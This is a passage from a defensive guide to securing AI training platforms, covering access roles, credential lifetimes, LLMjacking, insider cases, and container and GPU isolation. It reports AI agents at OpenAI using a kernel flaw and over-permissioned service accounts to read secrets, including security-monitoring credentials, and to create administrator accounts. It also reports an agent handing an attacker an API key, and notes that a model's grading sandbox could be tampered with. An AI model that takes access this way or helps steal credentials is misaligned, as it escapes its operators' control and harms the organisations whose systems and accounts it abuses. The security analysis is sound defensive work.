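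With the old role, an attacker who took over the operator could start privileged pods on all 200 nodes and read every secret, including the management tool's credential for the second cluster. With the new role and the admission rules, the attacker controls no nodes unless they can escape their containers. If a kernel flaw let them escape, they could take over up to 150 nodes, which account for 300 of the platform's 510 points (59%), assuming the storage agent has already lost its right to create pods.

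Even without an escape, the attacker could stop every training job and read or write whatever `trainer` can, including checkpoints. Splitting training into five namespaces, each with 30 nodes, one operator and one `trainer` account, would cut the loss after an escape to 60 points, or 12%, and expose only one team's checkpoints. But then no job could use more than 30 nodes unless an administrator reassigned nodes between namespaces, and someone would have to update five operators. A large organisation might split off everyday experiments and give its flagship run its own namespace.

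### What two insider cases show about access for people

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. In an internal notice quoted in 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, the company accused him of attacking his team's model training in June and July by writing and altering code, and said he did it out of anger over how the team shared out resources. ByteDance said he had disrupted one research project in its commercialisation technology team and no official projects, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

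Fortune (2024) describes social media posts claiming that a trainee planted something like a virus in the training system and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called rumours about the losses and the involvement of more than 8,000 GPUs "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

Accounts also differ on what Tian did. A company insider told Chinese media in 2024 that Tian had repeatedly denied the attack and blamed another intern. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* and 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* report that by October 2026 he was telling Bloomberg he had been wrong to shut down a program another intern was running, and that he had wanted to free computing power for other researchers. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, which also draws on the Bloomberg interview, reports that he admitted deliberately contaminating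 other people's training to get more computing power for himself. Two of these three reports support the milder version, but all three are second-hand.

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and stripped him of all his wages, according to IT之家. A finding of breach of contract doesn't establish that he tampered with code.

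None of these accounts includes his permissions, and the control that would have stopped him depends on which version is true. If he shut down a colleague's program, separate Kubernetes namespaces or Slurm's ordinary user rights would have kept him from stopping other people's jobs. If he altered shared training code, requiring a second person to approve every change and letting jobs run only the approved version would have stopped him.

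The Hong Kong news report *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a criminal case in Beijing in which an old password still worked. A company told an engineering team three times in July and August 2024 to move its data to another cluster, and said the team would lose access to the old one. In September, an engineer named Wang logged in to the old cluster with his old password and used top-level administrator rights to delete another team's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after he had deleted 89 terabytes.

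Wang said he had thought the data was useless. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

The company had announced the end of the team's access but hadn't enforced it. His login would have failed if the access had expired on the announced date. Even with a working login, he couldn't have carried out the deletion if he had held only his own team's rights. Kubernetes has a related problem, according to its documentation. If a deleted user's bindings remain, anyone who can create an account with that user's name inherits the user's rights. Permission reviews should therefore cover people who have left as well as those who remain.

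### Defaults and approvals for people

On the example platform, only the `trainer` account should write checkpoints, and storage should block overwriting an existing one. Researchers can read their own team's checkpoints, and a separate cleanup job deletes old ones. These limits on writing protect a model from tampering, but anyone who can read a checkpoint can still copy it. Reading the weights of an important unreleased model therefore needs approval.

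Training code can follow a similar pattern. Researchers change their own branches freely and run them with limited rights, while changes to the shared library need a second person's approval. Nobody could review all 300 daily launches, but changes to the shared library are much rarer and affect many more jobs.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company managed people's access at the time. A service called AccessManager sent each request to approvers named in a policy. More than one person had to approve access to storage with model weights, and any merge of code into the branch from which OpenAI deployed its infrastructure. Grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles to people who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and a human checked its suggestions.

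Temporary permissions in Kubernetes need a separate service to remove them, because a binding has no end date and stays until something deletes it. Removing the permissions doesn't undo what the holder did with them. A person with administrator rights for one hour can create a new account or start a pod that outlasts the grant. After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. The service that ends a grant should also list the accounts, bindings and pods its holder created, and someone should check the list.

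Approvers who see dozens of routine requests a day will stop reading them, so a platform should require approval for only a few resources, such as unreleased weights, shared code and cluster administration. Staff also need a way to act at night when no approver answers. An emergency account can provide this if each use immediately alerts the security team and someone reviews it the next day.

### What OpenAI's 2026 incident showed

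The 2024 design also restricted programs' permissions, with role-based access control rules for research workloads, admission policies that limited container privileges, and a key-management service that released secrets only to authorised workloads and users. Two years later, OpenAI's agents became administrators of a cluster in the company's research environment.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) transcribes part of OpenAI's account at the Black Hat security conference. After taking over a machine through a known kernel flaw, the agents exploited service accounts with too many permissions and collected credentials until they controlled the cluster. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents took tokens for a build pipeline from a compromised worker and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the company's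 security monitoring tool. The agents also used another compromised identity to issue themselves tokens for controllers, the programs that manage objects on a cluster, and used those tokens to create a privileged pod.

How much this counts against the 2024 design is a matter of inference, because the 2024 post describes research infrastructure in general, the 2026 failures happened in a service for running models' code, and OpenAI may have changed a great deal in between. Still, the agents never had to ask an approver for anything, because they used credentials that programs already held, many of which were standing privileges. A platform can have careful approvals for its 60 researchers and still be easy to break into through a service account that nobody has reviewed since installation.

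The incident also shows that a written policy is not enough to limit permissions. A policy of least privilege had been in place since at least 2024, but some service accounts still had too many permissions in 2026. As the platform changes, an organisation therefore has to keep comparing the permissions its accounts hold with the permissions they use.

### What tight permissions cost researchers

Researchers object that limits on permissions slow them down and push them into workarounds. For example, a researcher who has to wait two days for access may borrow a colleague's login, which creates an access path that doesn't appear on any map of permissions.

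OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stricter standards for its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The measures included fewer standing privileges, stronger sandboxes, network isolation and the removal of shared services, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for any of them. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research environments, tested them against attacks and extended its monitoring. It also estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference computing power being monitored. The post supports the objection to security measures as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from permissions.

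A rough calculation for the example platform suggests that answering access requests faster would save far more time than requiring fewer approvals. If each of the 60 researchers asks for sensitive access twice a week and an approver spends five minutes on each request, approvals take 10 hours a week across the organisation. If each request also leaves the researcher idle for an hour, researchers lose 120 hours a week, equal to the time of three full-time researchers. Low-risk requests can go through automatically with an expiry date, and people who need the same access every week should get a narrow role that includes it.

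The two insider cases are weak evidence about workarounds, because neither involved someone evading a strict access rule. Both men reportedly wanted more computing power or storage than they had, and loose permissions let them take it at a colleague's expense. The cases do suggest that permissions should come with a fair way to request more resources, because scarcity is itself a motive for misuse.

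In a 2024 post, OpenAI called exceptions vital in some cases, provided other controls made up for them. An exception should have an owner and an end date, or it becomes another standing privilege. The platform team can record how long requests wait and how often people renew the same exception. If half the researchers renew one every week, the role is probably too narrow for the work and the team should change it.

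## Limiting what a stolen credential opens and for how long

An attacker takes over an identity by stealing its credential, which is the password, key or token that proves the identity to other systems. Narrow permissions limit what the thief can then do. A platform can also limit how long a credential works, which systems accept it and how much money someone can spend with it.

### Where credentials lie and what they open

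Seven kinds matter most on an AI platform. SSH, in the table below, is the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine.

| Credential | Where it usually lies | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Environment variables, configuration files, laptops | Everything its cloud account may do, often from anywhere on the internet |
| Service-account token | A file inside the pod | The cluster's API, and cloud services that trust the cluster |
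| Machine identity | The cloud's instance metadata service | The node's cloud role, which often covers images and disks |
| Registry or source-control token | Build systems, laptops, cluster secrets | Private images and code, sometimes with the right to replace them |
| Model API key | Environment variables, AI agents, model gateways | Paid calls to a model, sometimes an unreleased one |
| SSH key | Laptops, and platforms that set up machines for customers | A command line on every machine that trusts the key |
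| Signing key | The control plane, the build system or a key service | New tokens, or software that looks genuine |

Machine identities and most service-account tokens expire automatically. The others often work until someone revokes them, which can take a long time. *Cloud Threat Highlights*, a half-year review by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that credentials stolen in early 2026 turned up in other groups' operations months later.

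Environment variables are the first place to check, because they are a convenient place to keep keys and an attacker who can run code in a container can usually read all of them. On 30 October 2026, Wiz reported that nine platforms for building and hosting AI applications had disclosed security incidents that month. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives a total of 14 by early November. According to the public reports, attackers looked for stored environment variables, especially keys to AI models. Wiz found no vulnerability common to the platforms and too little evidence to blame a single group.

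### How long a stolen token stays valid

Suppose a token is valid for L hours and its owner replaces it when it expires. If a thief copies it at a random moment, it stays valid for another L/2 hours on average. That is 12 hours for a 24-hour token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

The real figure is often a little higher because the kubelet replaces a pod's token after 80% of its lifetime, L. A thief who reads the current token therefore has between 0.2L and L left, or 0.6L on average, which is 36 minutes for a one-hour token. An attacker who can request a new token gets the whole lifetime, as the intruder at Hugging Face did with the storage driver's 24-hour tokens.

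Wiz's October findings suggest how much these hours matter. Infobae reports that Wiz traced two companies' keys that attackers had stolen through one of the affected platforms. Someone tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes. The first key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it was used for about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours. The second key was unused for a week, then used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Use of the two keys cost over $100,000 in total at list prices.

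A one-hour credential might still have worked in the first test, but even a 24-hour credential would have expired before the heavy use began. The companies also had days to revoke the keys and could have done so if they had noticed a call from an unfamiliar address. Fourteen calls would probably have been too few to trigger a spending alert.

Thieves who expect credentials to expire soon can act faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. On average, a stolen 24-hour token would stay valid for longer than that.

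Kubernetes nominally gives pods one-hour tokens, but on many clusters the API server makes them valid for up to a year so that old programs that read their token only once keep working. A stolen token may therefore work for as long as its pod exists. An administrator can switch off the extended validity after checking that no program still relies on it.

Short token lifetimes make jobs depend on the service that issues the tokens. If programs renew a one-hour token at 80% of its life, a 12-minute outage of that service can stop some of them. With a 24-hour token, the outage would have to last 4.8 hours. Expired credentials crashed Beam's training run, so a platform should test renewal on a small job that runs longer than the token's lifetime.

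### Giving workloads an identity instead of a key

Workload identity replaces the cloud key in an environment variable with an exchange that a program repeats whenever it needs access:

1. The cluster gives the pod a signed token that names its service account.
2. The pod sends this token to the cloud's token service.
3. The token service checks the signature against the cluster's public key and finds the cloud role that an administrator has tied to that service account.
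4. It returns a temporary credential for the role, often valid for an hour.

The pod then holds no permanent cloud key to steal. But an attacker who stays inside the pod can repeat the exchange as often as the program can, so short credential lifetimes only help once defenders have shut the attacker out.

Credential lifetimes can also add up. A thief can exchange a one-hour pod token in its last minute for a cloud credential that lasts another hour, for almost two hours in all. If the pod is deleted, the cluster soon rejects its token, but the cloud's token service usually checks only the signature and expiry date, so it keeps accepting the token until it expires.

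### Blocking the metadata service

A cloud machine gets its own credentials from the instance metadata service, at a fixed address that only programs on that machine can reach. The service generally can't distinguish between those programs, so a pod that can reach the address can obtain the credentials for the node's role. Once pods have their own identities, few need the service and an administrator can block it. It is best to set up the identities before blocking the service, since some programs will have relied on the node's role without anyone knowing.

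A network rule can drop traffic from pods to the cloud metadata service's address. AWS can also limit the service's replies to one network hop, so they normally reach the machine but not a pod behind it. On Google's managed clusters, each node can run a substitute service that gives each pod its own identity.

All of these leave gaps. Pods that share the node's network, as many monitoring and storage agents do, can usually get around the first two. An attacker who controls the node can query the service directly. The node's role therefore has to be narrow even where the block works. At Hugging Face, the narrow role stopped the intruder from changing cloud resources. The block also does not protect keys stored in files or environment variables.

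### Limiting which systems accept a credential

A token can name its audience, the service that should accept it. Every other service should refuse it, even though the signature is genuine. For example, a token that lets a build machine upload images should not also let it read build records.

According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, an intruder used an unknown flaw on 20 October 2026 to read a build credential from a host machine at Railway, a company that hosts applications. The credential was meant for tasks such as uploading container images, but its use was not limited to them, and an internal workflow system also accepted it. That system held a copy of Railway's source code, which revealed a misconfigured identity binding in the deployment pipeline. From there the intruder reached a machine that could decrypt customers' environment variables.

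TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* adds that the intruder first tried the credential on various other systems, which refused it, but one system that accepted it was enough for the break-in. The later steps also involved temporary cloud credentials. Their short life didn't help because the whole intrusion took about 26 hours. Railway estimates that the intruder may have decrypted the variables of up to 100,000 workspaces, and that unauthorised use of customers' AI keys came to $740,000.

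An audience limit works only if every receiving service checks it, so a tester should present each kind of token to the services that ought to refuse it. The limit doesn't prevent misuse at the service the token is for. Preventing that requires a separate credential for each workload, cluster and environment, with rights to nothing else.

When development and production share credentials, a break-in to one can spread to the other, as happened at Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that an attacker entered a development cluster on 26 October through a monitoring dashboard that still had its default password. Machine credentials found there also worked in production, which the attacker reached on 29 October. Chainstack cut off the access two days later. The exposed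 data included customers' names, email addresses and password hashes. The break-in would have exposed much less if those credentials had worked only in development.

Suppliers need separate credentials too. The code-editor company Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. According to Inc. Russia, an attacker took that key in Fireworks' October breach, found more credentials in the exposed information and used them to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last activity on 1 November, eight days after the attacker entered Fireworks' systems.

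Separate credentials give little protection when they sit together in one secret, like the 136 keys at Hugging Face.

### SSH keys and the possible exposure at NVIDIA Brev

A plain SSH key has no expiry date. Each machine keeps a list of public keys it accepts for login, and a stolen private key works on that machine until someone removes the matching public key from the list.

Brev is an NVIDIA platform on which developers use GPU machines in the cloud. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity there from 4 to 20 October 2026. The information at risk included the SSH keys that Brev had set up for customers' machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It reported no cost and didn't explain how the intruder got in, so outsiders can't tell which boundary failed. The keys apparently stayed valid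 until NVIDIA replaced them, which suggests they had no time limit.

SSH certificates limit how long a stolen credential works. A central authority signs a person's public key with an expiry time, perhaps eight hours away, and machines accept the authority's signature instead of keeping a list of keys. An eight-hour certificate copied at a random moment would work for another four hours on average. But a session that is already open can continue after the certificate expires, and an attacker with enough rights on the machine can add a permanent key of their own. Certificates also make the authority's signing key the most valuable key on the platform.

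### Signing keys that nobody can copy

Short token lifetimes give no protection against a stolen signing key. The thief can sign a new token at any time, for any identity the key covers, with any expiry date. The key stays useful until every program that checks signatures has dropped the matching public key. Suppose 24 services refresh their list of trusted keys every hour, but a second cluster keeps a copy that someone has to edit by hand. If the edit takes three days, the thief can use the key against that cluster until it is done.

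The best protection is to make the key impossible to export. A hardware security module, or a cloud service built on one, keeps the key inside and returns only signatures. By default, Kubernetes reads the key that signs service-account tokens from a file on the control plane, but recent versions can have an outside service do the signing. If Hugging Face had kept its key for identity tokens in such a module, the intruder could not have copied it.

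An attacker who controls the program that requests signatures can still request them until defenders cut that program off, and anything signed before then will still look genuine. The module often sees only a short digest of what it signs, so it can't refuse to sign a token with a ten-year lifetime. Verifiers have to reject such tokens instead, for example by accepting only lifetimes of an hour or less. Malicious software with a valid signature is harder to deal with because software signatures are meant to last, so the build system should keep a log of everything it signs.

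Replacing a signing key is also easier when tokens are short-lived. In a planned change, the operator adds the new public key to all verifiers, starts signing with the new private key, waits one token lifetime for the old tokens to expire, and then removes the old public key. Using one-hour tokens instead of one-year tokens cuts that wait from a year to an hour. If the signing key is stolen, the operator has to remove the old public key immediately. This also invalidates every genuine token signed with the stolen key, so each workload needs a new one at once.

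### Stolen access to AI models

Model API keys are now worth stealing just for the access they give to models. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running AI models on another organisation's account without permission, or reselling that access. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many model providers don't limit how many tokens (units of text) an account may use, and they bill periodically. The owner may therefore learn of a theft only when the bill arrives.

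Google's threat analysts and its incident-response company Mandiant described the trade in stolen AI access in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), which Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) summarises. Some groups break into companies, and others run gateways that pool the stolen access and sell subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* gives the example of Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for access that would legitimately cost $100 to $250. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), Google had earlier found discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account. Revoking one key protects its owner but does little to disrupt such a seller.

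Some incidents cost victims over $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total before they revoked the access, according to the report as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. At $100,000 a day, a credential that works for another 12 hours costs its owner $50,000, and one that works for another 30 minutes costs about $2,100. These are Google's worst cases and are a poor guide to the usual bill.

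The best-documented case is a smaller one at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that an attacker had used one of its API keys for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, or $28,600 a day, but the model's developer had given METR free credits. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held the key. A flaw in the dashboard silently switched off its login check, and the attacker got the key by asking an agent for it.

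METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations normally use huge volumes of tokens and produce many odd errors. Its usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. The credits were free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and the key had no setting to impose one. METR did limit the exposure by separating access to public models from access to unreleased ones, since the researcher had access only to the public models. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where it can and expanded its monitoring.

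A short lifetime alone would have done little to protect METR, because the attacker had added an SSH key to the machine and could have collected each new API key as it arrived. A spending cap would have limited the loss. Suppose each of the example platform's 60 researchers spends up to $500 a day on outside models. If they share one key, its cap must be at least $30,000 a day to allow normal spending, and on a quiet day a thief could spend $28,600, the amount taken from METR, without reaching it. If each researcher has a separate key capped at $500 a day, a thief with one key can spend at most $10,500 in three weeks.

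The cap should be in money because the cost of a call varies widely. Calls made with the two keys that Wiz traced cost about four cents each. According to Help Net Security, Jet Night's supplier made over 500,000 calls in under eight hours at a cost of nearly $1 million, or close to $2 a call. Infor.pl doesn't clearly tie that cost to those eight hours, so the true cost per call may be lower.

Usage caps fail if the thief can change them. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026) describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account with an exposed GitHub token, then requested a larger GPU quota and ran big machines at the company's expense. In other incidents that Mandiant investigated, intruders turned on AI services that had been off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an attacker who kept creating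 and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits. Caps therefore have to cover the whole billing account as well as each key, and no workload should be allowed to raise quotas, enable services or create accounts.

A thief with a capped key can still read any data the key gives access to, and can stop the owner's work by using up the day's allowance. Some organisations keep the provider's keys in a gateway and give each agent a separate, limited key, so that a compromised agent can't reveal the provider's keys. The gateway then needs the same protection as any other store of credentials, since an attacker exploited a flaw in one gateway, LiteLLM, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

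### The order of revocation

After a theft, the order in which a team replaces credentials matters because some credentials can create others. A team that starts with the model keys while the attacker still controls the secret store will have to replace those keys again.

1. Cut the attacker off from the compromised component, so that replacements don't leak as they arrive.
2. Revoke whatever can issue credentials: signing keys, access to the secret store, and accounts that may create keys or tokens.
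3. Revoke administrator credentials for clouds and clusters, and end the sessions that came from them.
4. Revoke tokens that can change code or images, which could let the attacker back in through an update.
5. Revoke the rest, starting with whatever does the most damage per hour.
6. Search for accounts, keys and machines that the attacker created, and remove them.

If responders can disable a credential in a minute without stopping important work, they should do it right away. This applies to most model API keys. Replacing a signing key everywhere may take hours, so that work should start while other responders isolate the compromised component.

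Putting a new key in a program's configuration doesn't disable the old one. Someone has to revoke the old key at the provider that issued it, as menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out. Disabling a Google Cloud key stops new logins, but short-lived tokens obtained earlier can work for up to an hour, according to Railway's advice as reported in menow.fr's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications*. Disabling the whole service account cuts off more, but also stops every legitimate program that uses it. If stolen access runs up $100,000 a day in model usage, waiting an hour costs about $4,200, which may be cheaper than stopping a serving fleet. Waiting is much harder to justify if the account can alter released weights.

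The same key may be in use on a laptop, in a build system and in production. When replacing it, a team without a list of its copies will either break something or leave a program running on the old key, so the team should make that list before an incident. Where logs can't show which secrets the attacker read, the safe course is to assume that all environment variables have leaked and replace every credential in them, as Northflank, another of the October platforms, recommended to its customers.

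Leaving some stolen credentials valid after a breach can lead to serious further damage. Zeabur, a hosting platform with seven listed employees, was breached in August 2026 and again in October, and it says the October intruders may have used credentials taken in August. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that the second breach affected 321,810 accounts and exposed over 3.2 million records of environment variables. Five days after that breach, Zeabur announced that it would close by the end of the year, citing the growing complexity of its infrastructure as well as the security failures.

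## Separating workloads that share machines and GPUs

Even a short-lived credential is exposed if another tenant on the same machine can read it. Operators can keep tenants apart with anything from separate user accounts to separate clusters. The options differ in what tenants still share and in what an attacker gains by breaking out. In the table below, the hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines.

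| Level | What tenants still share | What a break-out gives | Cost for GPU work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process with its own user account | Kernel, GPU driver, installed software | The node | None |
| Container | Kernel, GPU driver | The node | Slight network delay under Kubernetes |
| Container with a user-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel behind a filter, GPU driver | The node, usually after a second flaw | Grows with the number of system calls |
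| Lightweight virtual machine (Kata) | Hypervisor, hardware | The node, after a hypervisor flaw | Extra memory, slower start, and probably the slowdown of a full virtual machine |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware | The node, after a hypervisor flaw | 13% on average in one set of training tests |
| Dedicated node | Control plane, network, storage | The node and its agents' credentials | Idle GPUs |
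| Separate cluster | Management tools, staff accounts, sometimes storage | One cluster | Idle GPUs, data copying, more administration |

### From a process to a separate cluster

Ordinary Slurm jobs are separated by Unix accounts, the weakest of these boundaries. A container also gets its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, but one kernel flaw can defeat both the account and container boundaries.

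Containers slow GPU work very little. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues measured a network latency of about 2.22 microseconds for small messages, both on the bare machine and in containers started through Slurm. Under Kubernetes it was about 3.11 microseconds, and they attribute the increase to the network boundary around each pod. Large transfers still reached the full 200 gigabits per second.

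*Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, an iximiuz Labs post by a specialist in Linux containers, advises operators to stop running untrusted workloads on a shared kernel and warns that user namespaces may increase the risk.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the machine. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts. The Sentry receives the container's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel, and handles most of them itself. The Gofer handles files for the Sentry. Each container has its own gVisor kernel, so hostile code can reach the machine's kernel only through the smaller set of requests that gVisor makes.

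According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), gVisor isolates less strongly than a virtual machine because it still relies on the machine's operating system. It also lacks some system calls, so some programs won't run. For GPU jobs, gVisor passes requests to the machine's own NVIDIA driver, so an attacker could exploit flaws in that driver.

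Kata Containers starts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who compromises that kernel controls only the virtual machine and needs a hypervisor flaw to reach the node. A full virtual machine protects the node similarly, but someone must patch its complete operating system. Kubernetes can run some pods as ordinary containers and others under gVisor or Kata, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) explains, so operators can reserve the stronger isolation for the code that needs it.

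A virtual machine usually gets a GPU by passthrough, where the hypervisor gives the virtual machine direct control of the whole device. *MaLV-OS* (2025) measured an average overhead of 13% on MLPerf, a standard set of training benchmarks. The overhead grew with the number of GPUs and was worse for jobs that prepare a lot of data on the CPU. Earlier work found almost no overhead, so it depends on the hardware and the job. If training took 13% longer on the example platform, moving all 1,200 training GPUs into virtual machines would reduce their output by the equivalent of about 138 GPUs. Kata can also use passthrough, but operators should measure its overhead on their own jobs.

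A dedicated node mainly protects tenants from each other. The node still holds its agents' credentials, such as the storage agent's token on the example platform. Untrusted code should therefore run in a virtual machine even on a dedicated node, because this puts a second kernel between an attacker and those credentials.

With separate clusters, administrator rights on one give no rights on another, unless they share a management credential as on the example platform.

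### Why Amazon runs model-written code in ordinary containers

Some large services accept a shared kernel. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs the code that its models write during reinforcement learning. The service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks and ran up to 11,858 at once. Each sandbox is an ordinary container with a writable file system, no system-call filter and no user namespace, and the model's code runs in it as root, the administrator account.

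The team had practical reasons. On its cloud, running small virtual machines would have required either bare-metal machines or nesting them inside other virtual machines. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic, so adopting it could have weakened that protection. The team hasn't measured gVisor's overhead and doesn't claim to protect against a malicious co-tenant.

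*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends more protection for model-written code: a separate kernel, a non-root user, a read-only file system, an image pinned by its digest, resource limits and no service-account token. Sandman already withholds the token and limits resources. Agents that install software may need root and a writable file system, but adding a system-call filter would probably take little effort.

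Sandboxes also need protection from other workloads. A check of an earlier version of Sandman found that an unrelated pod could run commands inside its sandboxes. If a sandbox grades a model's work, someone with that access could change the score the model learns from. Each sandbox now has its own access token, which callers must present with every command.

Running each sandbox in a virtual machine would tie up extra memory, mostly while the sandbox is waiting. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, a sandbox spent 74–91% of its life waiting for the model's next action while holding its processors and memory. But these sandboxes run on machines without GPUs, so stronger isolation would not leave any GPUs idle.

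### Sharing one GPU

Small jobs often need only part of a GPU. There are four common ways to share one:

- **Time slicing** gives programs short turns on the GPU. Each has its own memory addresses, but one program can use up the memory that the others need.
- **Multi-Process Service (MPS)** runs several programs' work at the same time. A serious error in one program can crash the others.
- **Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides the hardware into up to seven instances, each with its own processors and memory.
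- **Virtual GPU (vGPU)** gives each virtual machine a fixed amount of GPU memory and its own driver, while software on the host schedules the work.

| Method | Memory | Caches | Driver | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Separate addresses, common pool | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| MPS | Separate addresses, common pool with optional limits | Shared | Shared, with a common server process | Shared |
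| MIG | Separate | Mostly separate | Shared between containers | Link to the CPU shared |
| vGPU | Separate | Shared, unless combined with MIG | Separate in each virtual machine, with common host software | Link to the CPU shared |
| Whole GPU in confidential mode | Separate | Separate | Separate | Traffic to the CPU encrypted |

Other software enforces GPU limits by intercepting each program's calls to the GPU. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) tested two such systems, HAMi and FCSP, on an NVIDIA A100. HAMi lowered overall performance by 18.5% and FCSP by 9.2%. HAMi also raised the time to launch work on the GPU from 4.2 to 15.3 microseconds. With four tenants running at once, both systems passed the memory-isolation test but controlled each tenant's share of the processors only approximately. Passing such a benchmark is weak evidence of protection against a hostile tenant, who may find a way around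 the interception.

Confidential computing protects a tenant's data from the platform's operator and from an attacker who controls the node. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU. Before sending any secrets, the tenant requests an attestation from the hardware, which is a signed statement of which software is running. If it is the expected software, the tenant releases the key that decrypts the model. An attacker on the node can stop the job but shouldn't be able to read the weights.

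This protection fails if the tenant's program is malicious or has a flaw, because the attacker is then inside the encrypted machine. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues reported an overhead of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries on NVIDIA's H100, mainly from moving data to and from the GPU.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, has broad rights on the machine, so a flaw in it can let a container take over the machine. NVIDIA has repeatedly fixed serious flaws in the toolkit since 2024.

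| Flaw | Last affected toolkit version | Last affected GPU Operator version | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 1.16.1 | 24.6.1 | Access to the node's files |
| CVE-2024-0136 | 1.17.0 | 24.9.0 | "Total" technical impact |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 1.17.3 | 24.9.1 | "Total" technical impact |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 1.17.7 | 25.3.0 | Running code with elevated permissions |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 1.19.0 | 26.3.1 | Running code and gaining further rights |

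The first entry is based on AVID, a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems. The "total" ratings come from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and appear in the GCVE vulnerability database. CISA also notes that a demonstration attack exists for the second flaw with that rating. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* describes CVE-2025-23266 and a related flaw. The newest entry dates from 1 July 2026 and has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

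In three of the five flaws, including the newest, the toolkit checks something and uses it a moment later, by which time an attacker may have changed it. Since this mistake has recurred after earlier fixes, operators should expect more such flaws.

Using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to attach devices to containers, reduced exposure to two of the flaws. Systems using CDI avoided CVE-2024-0132, and the GCVE record for CVE-2025-23266 lists them as affected only before version 1.17.5. The 2026 record has no such exception, so CDI can't replace updates.

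The July 2025 fix came in toolkit version 1.17.8, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. For the 2026 flaw, Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260* recommends installing a toolkit newer than 1.19.0 and a GPU Operator newer than 26.3.1, which also fixes the older flaws. Until users upgrade, it recommends limiting who can use the toolkit and who can reach the container management interfaces. An admission rule that accepts images only from the organisation's own registry also makes it harder to introduce a malicious image. With passthrough, the toolkit runs inside the virtual machine, so exploiting it doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the node.

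### Leaks that need no break-out

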